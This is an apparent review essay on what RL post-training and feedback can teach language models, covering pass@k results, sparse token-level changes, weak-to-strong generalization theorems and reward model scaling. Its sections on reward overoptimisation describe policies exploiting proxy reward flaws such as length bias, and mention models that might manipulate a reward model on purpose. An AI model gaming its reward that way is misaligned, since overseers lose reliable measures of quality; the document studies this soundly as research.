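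The base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a model can guess it by luck with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one sound argument for most of them. Lucky guesses are less likely in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and the pattern there was much the same.

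Their claim that base models consistently win at large $k$ is a little too strong. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six training algorithms they compared finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Part of their evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's solutions is an analysis of the probability the base model assigned to them, which covered only two problems. They also limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would change it.

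*What Broke & Why* reports a smaller result that fits the same pattern. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that random or incorrect rewards also raised mathematics scores in one family of base models. Random rewards carry no information about which answer is right, so the improvement must have come from something those models could already do.

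### How few choices training changes

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, describe this kind of training as sparse policy selection. In four pairs of base and trained models, they had the base model write solutions and recorded, at every token (a word or piece of a word), which token the trained model would have put next. The two models disagreed at roughly 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model spread its probability over several continuations. At those positions, the trained model's token was typically the base model's second or third choice. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions.

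In the next experiment, the base model wrote the text, and the trained model's token replaced its own wherever the two disagreed. The resulting accuracy exactly matched the trained model's. This was practically guaranteed, because both models always took their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. The control is more informative, because putting random alternatives at the same positions did not help, which shows that it matters which token goes there. An adapter with less than 0.5% of the model's weights also matched the trained model on two benchmarks after learning to imitate it on 100 problems.

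If so little changes, a much cheaper method might be enough. Akgül and colleagues took 50 problems that the base model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, generated 20 attempts at each, and trained an adapter only at the positions where the model was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two models trained from the same base by full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. The adapter cost about $5 to train, compared with estimates of $600 and $6,300 for the other two models. Akgül and colleagues call their method RL-free, which is debatable because it still makes choices from correct attempts more likely and choices from failed attempts less likely. It also needs the same right-or-wrong labels, and it leaves out every problem that the base model never solves.

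In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether "selection" merely strengthens the model's existing preferences. They used 120 AIME problems on which reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model, which gives extra weight to its more likely answers, brought no consistent gain. Having the base model use the trained model's token at about 4% of positions raised accuracy to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, raised it to 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models later disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

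The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so it could carry out most of the reasoning, but on its own it did not reliably make the choices that led to a correct answer. Changing a few tokens can also have a large effect. The answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

### Training that goes beyond the starting model

The best reply to Yue and colleagues is to find problems that a model can solve after training but practically never solved before. ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, reported such problems. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a setting where they could observe how training makes such problems solvable.

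A small model was pretrained from scratch on an artificial language of replacement rules. A rule might expand "b" into "dff" or, in reverse, contract "dff" back to "b". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needed shortcuts, but its pretraining data contained none.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, which puts its average success rate on them below about one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only well-formed answers ending in the right symbol, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included no problems that hard. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", it could go straight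 from "bae" to "a". Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check which shortcuts were valid.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. After a first stage that taught only single steps, the model rarely solved a problem too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that no stage of training had demonstrated or required.

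A sceptic can point out that a length limit makes these problems hard. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits when the solution fitted within the limit, so arguably it could already simplify circuits and learned to do it in fewer words. The objection is fair, but people also count it as learning when a student replaces a page of working with a lemma.

The experiment also suggests that the length of training matters. In the artificial language, merged steps overtook single ones only after about 12,500 training steps. A simpler method, which imitates the model's own successful attempts, was ahead early on and then levelled off. The training in Yue and colleagues' table stopped at 450 steps. The models and tasks differ too much to compare the two counts, but a short run could miss such a change.

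Other studies support a middle position. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which models first learned functions $f$ and $g$ separately, and reinforcement learning then helped them learn $f(g(x))$. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have been trained on such combinations. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that training can instil behaviour the base model almost never shows if the reward is correct and dense (given for progress along the way as well as for the final result). It also finds that a response is much easier to teach if the base model already produces it fairly often.

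Pretraining still had a large effect in the replacement-rule experiment. The model formed shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining text contained runs of consecutive contractions. The same proportion of contractions scattered through the text was not enough. The defensible version of the selection claim is therefore that feedback can build new procedures, but only from parts that pretraining has supplied in a usable form.

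### What would count as a new ability

Nobody can show that a language model completely lacked an ability before training, because the model assigns at least a tiny probability to any text and could produce a correct proof by chance given enough attempts. A usable test of whether training added an ability therefore has to limit the number of attempts. The trained model should use valid reasoning to solve, in a few attempts, problems that it has not trained on and that the starting model fails to solve in many times that number. If the claim is about reinforcement learning, the solutions also have to come from the model's own attempts.

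Cai and colleagues' study shows why that last condition matters. For each of five models, they found the problems it solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. The models can clearly do more than before, but part of what they learned came from the teacher, so the result does not show what right-or-wrong labels can achieve alone.

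### How far a little feedback goes

The second claim goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023), which turned a pretrained model into a good assistant by training it on 1,000 example answers. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which style of answer to use. On this account, GPT-3 had already learned the facts about knuckles and only needed some indication that it should answer like a doctor rather than a folk remedy site.

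Critics soon found results that did not fit this view. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) showed that performance keeps improving as fine-tuning data grows, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few examples bring out everything a model can do. Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained only a model's output layer and found that this was not enough for good mathematical reasoning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that nobody had defined "superficial". They propose measuring the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score, where the program may contain a prompt, some training data or a set of adapter weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many hard tasks. Their results support it for moderate scores. On GSM8K's school mathematics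 problems, the pretrained models scored below 30%, and a program of about half a kilobyte raised the largest one to 72.2%. Reaching the best possible score can take a far longer program. The smallest model's improvement levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes.

This supports the claim that pretraining supplies most of what the task requires. It is weaker evidence that a few labels are enough, because the measure covers only the finished program, not the data used to find it. For example, someone may have found a half-kilobyte prompt by testing many prompts on labelled problems and keeping the best.

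Later training can also hide information that a model still has. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines a decline in models' ability to recognise their own texts after post-training. The models' internal representation of the text largely survived, but they no longer used it in the same way to answer.

### Architecture or training procedure

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that the design of systems that predict text one token at a time will keep them from reaching human-level intelligence. He thinks a better design would learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$. If $e$ is 0.1%,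 that probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.15% for 6,500.

The formula implies that longer answers should be less accurate. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens, twice the length of the base model's, and were nearly twice as accurate. Models can also recover from errors. In a solution that Yue and colleagues reproduce, a base model calculates that a negative number of residents own four items, writes that this is impossible, tries again and gets the correct answer, 73. The argument from accumulated errors therefore looks weak for mathematics, though this doesn't refute LeCun's wider position, which also concerns physical understanding and planning.

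A limit set by architecture should persist however a model is trained. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning did not persist under distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model they tested had the same architecture and size as its base model, yet its pass@k was well above the base model's throughout. The layout and number of weights therefore do not explain why reinforcement learning stayed within the base model's range. Richer supervision raised the ceiling, which is a problem for anyone citing the original result as proof that the model alone sets the limit.

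In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel criticizes how language models learn. Employees are useful largely because they improve on the job by taking in comments and noticing their own mistakes. A language model may pick up a user's preferences during a conversation, but it loses this understanding when the conversation ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

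For Patel, a user's feedback can be clear and correct and still have no lasting effect, because nothing in the procedure writes it into the weights. Akgül and colleagues' experiment shows that updating a model can be cheap, but it used a thousand marked attempts, while an employee may need to hear a comment only once. Updates also have side effects. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which models lost earlier knowledge when trained on new specialised tasks, and the falling pass@256 in the table above shows a similar but narrower loss.

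Language models improved enormously at mathematics and programming during 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to argue that their architecture had already reached its limit in those fields. The gains are much weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check the answers. They also don't resolve the problem Patel raised, because a better-trained model may still forget what its user taught it yesterday.

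### What this view predicts

If the model sets the limit, improving the labels without changing the model should soon stop helping. Suppose we train the starting model from the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.5. On half the questions in a test, it gives the true answer 20% of the time before training, and on the other half it never produces the true answer during training. If 73 judges in 100 choose the true answer when they see it, the trained model gets 32% of the test right. With 88 judges in 100 it gets 47%, and with 99 it gets 50%. Even perfect labels would not raise the score further; only a better starting model or a different kind of supervision could.

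An early plateau would not prove that the model lacked the skill. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from a verifier, yet the trained model answered only 28% of held-out problems correctly on its first attempt, while the base model solved 69% at least once in 256 attempts. Some of those solutions may have been lucky, but if most were sound, training levelled off far below what the model could already do. That would suggest that the training procedure set the limit.

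## The case that the limit lies in how model and signal interact

In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a small model, at about the level of GPT-2, on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained the much more capable GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 made fewer errors than the small model, so the labels alone did not set the limit. It also did worse than when it was trained on correct labels, so its own capacity was not the only limit either.

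Researchers call this weak-to-strong training. The weak model (the supervisor) stands in for people, and the strong model (the student) stands in for a system more capable than people. Theorists have since tried to explain how a student trained to imitate its supervisor can outperform it.

### Which errors a student copies

Suppose a supervisor scores health claims that have three independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The feature $u$ records whether studies support the claim, $z$ whether it is popular, and $v$ whether its wording is confident. The correct score is $2u$, but popularity and confident wording sway the supervisor, who gives $2u+z+v$. The error is therefore $z+v$. Because the features are independent and average zero, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, 1 + 1 = 2.

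Suppose a student's pretraining lets it use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Its best fit to the labels is then $2u+z$. This reproduces the supervisor's error about popularity but not the one about wording, so the student's squared error is 1, half the supervisor's.

The supervisor makes the wording error every time, but this student can't represent anything that predicts the error, so it acts like random noise. A student can therefore remove some errors that all the judges on a panel share, even though adding more judges would not remove them.

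Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. Let $f$ be the target, $g$ the supervisor's labels, $s$ the trained student, and $d$ the average squared difference between two of them. Then

$$d(s,f)\;\le\;d(g,f)-d(s,g)$$

The last term is the misfit, the error that remains after the student fits the labels as closely as it can. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount. In the example, the supervisor's error is 2, the misfit is 1 (the missing $v$), and the student's error is exactly 2 − 1 = 1.

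The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. Training picks the predictor closest to the labels from the set available to the student. If the target is also in that set, the lines from the trained student to the labels and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the target is therefore at least the sum of the squared lengths of those two lines.

This argument requires three conditions. First, the student must be able to represent the target. Second, it must be able to represent any blend of two predictors that it can represent individually. This holds when a developer trains only a model's final layer, but generally fails when all the weights change. Third, training must find the best fit over all possible data. Charikar and colleagues relax the first and third conditions, which adds error terms that shrink as the student gets closer to being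 able to represent the target and as the number of labels grows.

The theorem covers numerical predictions under squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification. This version requires minimising the KL divergence with the student's output and the supervisor's labels in the reverse of the usual order, so it does not directly cover standard classifier training.

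A student that fits its labels perfectly therefore has no misfit and gains nothing over its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, similarly show that for classification, the student's error can fall below the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. Training reduces that disagreement, so past some point further training works against the improvement.

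### Why an accurate supervisor may be a poor teacher

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that misfit can be a poor forecast of the gain if the student cannot fully represent the target. Misfit is appealing as a forecast because a developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. Li and Cai study students that are linear in their labels, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set.

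In the simplest case, the student again learns the closest fit it can represent. Split the supervisor's squared error into a part $E_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $E_{\text{out}}$ that it cannot, and let $A$ be the squared size of the part of the target that it cannot represent. Then

$$\text{supervisor's error}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student's error}=E_{\text{in}}+A$$

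The student's error includes $A$ but not $E_{\text{out}}$. Suppose $A$ is 2 and two supervisors each have a squared error of 5, made up of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. For the first supervisor, the larger part lies outside what the student can represent, so the student's error is 1 + 2 = 3, lower than the supervisor's. For the second, the larger part lies inside, so the student's error is 4 + 2 = 6, higher than the supervisor's.

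Li and Cai use another example to show that the developer cannot, in general, tell from a supervisor's labels which kind of supervisor it is. The example has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, of the same form as before, a student that can represent only $u$ and $z$, and a supervisor that gives $g_1=2u+z+v$. The target is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its opposite, $-\tfrac12u-v$. In both cases the student learns $2u+z$ and drops $v$.

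If the target is $\tfrac12u+v$, the supervisor's error is $1.5u+z$, which gives a squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The supervisor was right about $v$, so the student does worse by dropping it. The student's error is $1.5u+z-v$, which gives 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25. If the target is instead $-\tfrac12u-v$, the supervisor's error is $2.5u+z+2v$, which gives 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25. Dropping $v$ now halves the error in that direction, so the student's squared error is 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25.

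| | Target $\tfrac12u+v$ | Target $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Effect of training a student | 1 worse | 3 better |

The developer sees the same questions, the same labels and the same student in both worlds, and the misfit is 1 in both. The general formula for the gain shows what is missing. If $q$ is the part of the labels that the student drops, here $v$, then

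$$\text{gain}=\mathbb E[q^2]-2\,\mathbb E[f q]$$

The first term is the misfit, which can be computed without correct answers. The second term cannot be computed from any amount of unlabelled data, because it depends on whether the dropped part agreed with the target. The formula gives 1 − 2 = −1 in the first world and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

A second supervisor does not solve the problem. Li and Cai add one that gives $g_2=-2u+z-v$. The best mixture of labels puts a weight of 5/8 on $g_1$ in one world and 3/8 in the other. Equal weights give an extra squared error of 0.25 in either world, and no method that relies on unlabelled data can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

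If only these two targets are possible, one exact label is enough to tell which is correct, because the targets have opposite signs on every question. A developer who doesn't know that the target is one of these two can multiply each clean label by $u$ and average the results to estimate the one number needed to choose the mixture. With 100 exact labels, the expected extra error from a mixture chosen this way is 0.01.

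The number of clean labels a developer needs depends on the decision they inform, not on the size of the student. Deciding whether one supervisor helps takes more labels when the labels are noisy or the gain is close to zero. In simulations by Li and Cai, 100 to 110 labels were enough to judge anywhere from 2 to 256 supervisors at once if the student dropped the same part of every supervisor's signal. When the dropped parts were independent, the number needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range. The labels also have to cover the cases that matter. A kind of question that makes up one case in a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 random labels.

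A student model that learns shrunken versions of its labels can do better with wrong labels than with correct ones. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the student always learns to output half the value of its label, as heavy regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can cause. The student will output 0.5 if it is trained on the correct label, but will output the correct answer if it is trained on a wrong label of 2.

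These results depend on linearity. Training only a final layer is linear as long as the settings stay the same for every set of labels. Full fine-tuning is not linear, and neither is choosing new settings for each set. The paper's experiments all use synthetic data. In one constructed collection of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 with structured errors and 0.70 with unstructured ones. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors behave this way, so accuracy may still be a reasonable guide in practice.

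### What stops a student from copying everything

In the cases so far, the student avoided the supervisor's errors because it could not represent them. This explanation fits large language models poorly, because they can memorise enormous numbers of arbitrary labels. If they can fit all of a supervisor's errors, something other than limited capacity must prevent them from doing so.

Stopping training early may keep a student from copying many of its supervisor's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a fixed random first layer, in which training changes only the output weights. The supervisor learns from perfect labels and errs only because it has few neurons. The student has infinitely many neurons and learns from the supervisor's answers. The student learns the broad pattern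 of the target first, while many of the supervisor's errors lie in finer patterns that the student learns more slowly.

If the target is scaled to size 1, stopping training at the right time reduces the student's error to about the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error on the order of 0.01. No student in this model, however large, can do better than the square. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor, including its errors. A target that mixes broad and fine patterns may not allow the full improvement, because the best stopping time differs for each pattern. The main result also assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support but which has not been fully proven.

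In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show that a student can outperform its supervisor without early stopping. In their first model, both are the same kind of linear predictor and follow the same training rule to the end. The student can do better only if the number of examples the supervisor labels for it falls within a certain range. With too few, the student learns too little about the target. With as many examples as it has weights, it can solve for the supervisor's weights exactly and copy every error. In between, it may retain more of what the supervisor got right than of its errors. The range depends on the noise and on how the data vary, and it can consist of two separate intervals.

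When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than the supervisor, either the number of examples or the number of features can filter the supervisor's error. Whichever is scarcer determines how much of that error reaches the student. If examples are scarcer, adding too many removes the gain. If features are scarcer, more examples help, provided that the student has enough features to begin with. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, who found that beyond some point more labels from a weaker teacher drove the student's advantage towards zero. That matches the upper end of the range, but it does not show that the same mechanism caused it.

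A stronger student can also learn things that its supervisor cannot represent. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a simple image task with easy and hard clues. The supervisor, a linear network, can use only the easy clues and guesses when an image contains only hard ones. For example, it might recognise dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It would label a photograph correctly if both were visible, and the student, a nonlinear network, could learn from that photograph that the tail also means "dog". The student could then recognise a dog from behind.

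Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, such a student can make almost no errors on new images while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. In their experiments, training it until it agreed with all of them removed most of the benefit. This is evidence that filtering does not require a linear student, although the network has only two layers and the data are artificial.

The dog example works because easy and hard clues appear together. Without that overlap, the supervisor's labels contain no information about the hard clues. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear regression, finds that whatever the supervisor structurally lacks immediately limits how well the student can do. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students in experiments still tend to fall short of models trained on correct labels, and proposes using the supervisor's internal representations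 to pick out the weak labels that are probably right.

Filtering can also fail when the data the supervisor labels differ from its training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals in the less common setting for their species form a minority. If this minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and of the photographs it labels, the student outperforms the supervisor given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not do so even with unlimited labels, and its gain over the supervisor tends to shrink as the difference grows. Adding camels in pastures to the unlabelled photographs but not to the supervisor's training data could therefore reduce that gain.

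Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time on the examples it is most confident about. This improved results consistently across ten pairs of models, and it doesn't require anyone to mark which photographs belong to the minority.

### Where the extra information comes from

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor without violating the data-processing inequality, because the inequality limits information, not accuracy. For example, a supervisor that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has zero accuracy, but a student that knows to reverse its labels can recover every correct answer. Likewise, a student that knows that only $u$ matters can recover the target exactly from the labels $2u+z+v$.

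Pretraining is the obvious source of that knowledge. If it had already narrowed the earlier 1,024 possible targets to four, the bound would rule out success only below seven labels, instead of below 57. The supervisor's labels would be just as poor, but they would only need to distinguish between four targets.

The student's built-in biases are another source. In the model that Oliveira and Paquette study, the student has no pretraining. It improves on its supervisor because it learns broad patterns first and the target happens to be broad. Whether such a bias helps depends on the target. In the example from Li and Cai, the student's inability to use $v$ helps it in one world and hurts it in the other.

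A theorem about labels alone leaves out pretraining and the model's built-in preferences, so it cannot show that a pretrained model is unable to surpass its judges. But when two targets would produce identical labels, pretraining helps only if the pretraining text would have differed depending on which target was the real one, and a built-in preference helps only if it happens to favor the real one.

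### When neither change helps alone

On this view, a better model and better labels can help together even when neither helps alone, and a better model can also make results worse. The same three features give examples of each. The table shows the squared error of a student that can use only $u$ and $z$, and of a larger student that can also use $v$.

| Target | Labels | Smaller student | Larger student |
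|---|---|---|---|
| $2u+v$ | $2u$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2u+v$ | $2u+v$ | 1 | 0 |
| $2u$ | $2u+v$ | 0 | 1 |
| $2u$ | $2u$ | 0 | 0 |

When $v$ is part of the target but missing from the labels, reducing the smaller student's error requires both correcting the labels and enlarging the student. Someone who tried only one change would see no improvement and conclude that whatever they had changed was not the cause of the error. When $v$ is a mistake in the labels, only the larger student copies it.

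The view therefore predicts that the value of better labels will depend on the model, and that the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. It also predicts that training longer on the same flawed labels will often improve the student at first and then make it worse. Both simple views would have trouble explaining a student that outperforms its supervisor and then falls back to the supervisor's level.

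A larger model could copy more human errors or fewer, depending on how easily it can represent them. Random slips should be hard to represent, but a liking for flattery or long answers is probably easy, since pretraining text contains many examples of it.

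## What happens when the model grows and the labels stay the same

If the model's capacity sets the limit, a larger model trained on the same labels should make fewer errors. If the labels set it, errors should stop falling beyond some model size. If the two interact, a larger model should make fewer errors of some kinds but as many or more of others. Most experiments on this vary the size of the reward model, because it learns directly from the labels.

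### Early comparisons of size and data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would choose. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion weights, and the training sets had between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%. Over the full ranges, that comes to roughly 11% for size and 3% for data, so larger models predicted people's choices more accurately when trained on the same labels.

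Making the model larger had not removed an error that is hidden in its average accuracy. When people edited summaries to improve them, the model with 6.7 billion weights picked the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for other people. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model picked it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found much the same for conversations. Each doubling of model size or data brought a roughly constant gain, though the pattern was less regular on some kinds of data, including the Reddit summaries.

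Later work suggests that adding data is a less dependable way to improve results. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that adding examples brought no improvement for most datasets on most tasks. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from a safety dataset did better than 140,000 from a more general one.

### A gold model in place of the judges

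These experiments mostly tested reward models on more labels of the same kind, which cannot show how far the labels are from the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, the one the gold model scored higher always counted as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from up to 90,000 of these choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

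They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, has the policy write $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They measured how far either method had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

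with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it back down. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight from earlier.) Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it as an advance prediction at 60,000.

Some invented numbers show why $\beta$ matters. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, best-of-$n$ peaks at a gain of 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per question, then falls back to zero at $d=5$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead, the peak doubles to 2.5, but reaching it would take around 200 billion answers per question, so in practice nobody would see the decline.

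When Gao and colleagues enlarged the reward model while keeping the labels and the policy fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely moved and $\beta$ fell. So a larger reward model helped mainly by letting the policy optimise against it for longer before true quality dropped.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two faults in a reward model: noise in its scores and poor extrapolation to unfamiliar answers. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in truth. Half the apparent gain is noise, but optimising harder still improves true quality. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in true quality, and they attribute most of the fall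 to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, for instance, the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. On this reading, a larger reward model extrapolates better from the same labels.

The number of labels had a separate effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, though some of OpenAI's internal results disagreed on this point. Above 2,000, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same labels four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct labels made a substantial difference.

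Enlarging the policy had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy of 6 billion weights started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from training. True reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for both sizes, with almost the same gap between predicted and true reward, so the larger policy does not seem to have found the reward model's flaws sooner. The comparison dates from 2022 and covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models able to manipulate a reward model on purpose.

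### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected real people's preferences at a much larger scale from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave about 15 million pairs, which they used once each to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights. They had also tried Reddit and Quora, but reward models trained on StackExchange did better on every benchmark they checked.

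The results depended heavily on the test.

- In adversarial tests, the reward model has to reject an answer that reads well but contains a planted error, misses the point or leaves something out. Loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to the right choice) fell steadily with more data at all three sizes.
- In objective tests, one answer is correct and the other is not. The smallest model did not improve on any of these. The middle one improved weakly on some and got worse on harder ones, such as the graduate science questions of GPQA. The largest improved on all of them.
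- In subjective tests, the right choice is whatever a judge preferred. Loss soon stopped falling, and on some tests it rose. The smallest model did worse than the other two, but there was little to choose between 7 and 72 billion weights.

The objective results are the best evidence here that model capacity can limit learning. All three models trained on the same votes, but only the largest consistently learned to recognise correct answers from them.

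Wang and colleagues also saw the largest model's training loss drop suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. They call this a moment of epiphany, in which the model found a more general representation of preferences. That may be right, but the evidence is a single drop in one training run.

In another experiment, they trained models on smaller, conventional preference datasets. The table gives accuracy for models trained without the forum votes, so it compares two model sizes trained on the same labels. The scores are adjusted for differences in length and formatting.

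| Test | 7,000 labels, 7B | 7,000 labels, 72B | 800,000 labels, 7B | 800,000 labels, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of Chatbot Arena users | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| Helpfulness as judged by GPT-4 | 74.3% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| Correct answers, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 63.6% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Correct answers, GPQA (graduate science) | 56.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
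| Correct answers, MATH (competition mathematics) | 71.0% | 69.9% | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 87.9% |

With the larger dataset, a model ten times the size was 11 points better at spotting correct answers on MMLU-Pro but only 2 points better at predicting users' votes. On MATH, model size made almost no difference, while the larger dataset added 8 or 9 points. On GPQA, the larger model scored about 1 point higher with the smaller dataset and 5 points higher with the larger dataset, an interaction of the kind described in the previous section. The two datasets differ in source as well as size, and gaps of a point or two could be luck. Even so, the benefit of a larger model varies across the six rows.

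### Why the subjective tests stopped improving

Wang and colleagues suspect that their models and the judges favoured different styles. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They matched voters' choices 82% of the time when voters had chosen the longer answer and 57% of the time when voters had chosen the shorter. With more training, accuracy rose in cases where voters had chosen the shorter answer and held steady in the others. Many judges like long answers, so a model that stops favouring them can score lower even as it improves in every other way.

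To test this, they fitted a correction that added the difference in length and formatting to the difference in the model's scores. The correction revealed an advantage for the largest model on two of the three subjective tests, but results on all three still failed to improve with more training data. Loss had also stopped falling on HelpSteer2, whose labels came from trained annotators under strict quality control, and the correction barely changed the results there. Style therefore explains part of why size seemed not to help, but not why loss stopped falling as data grew, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

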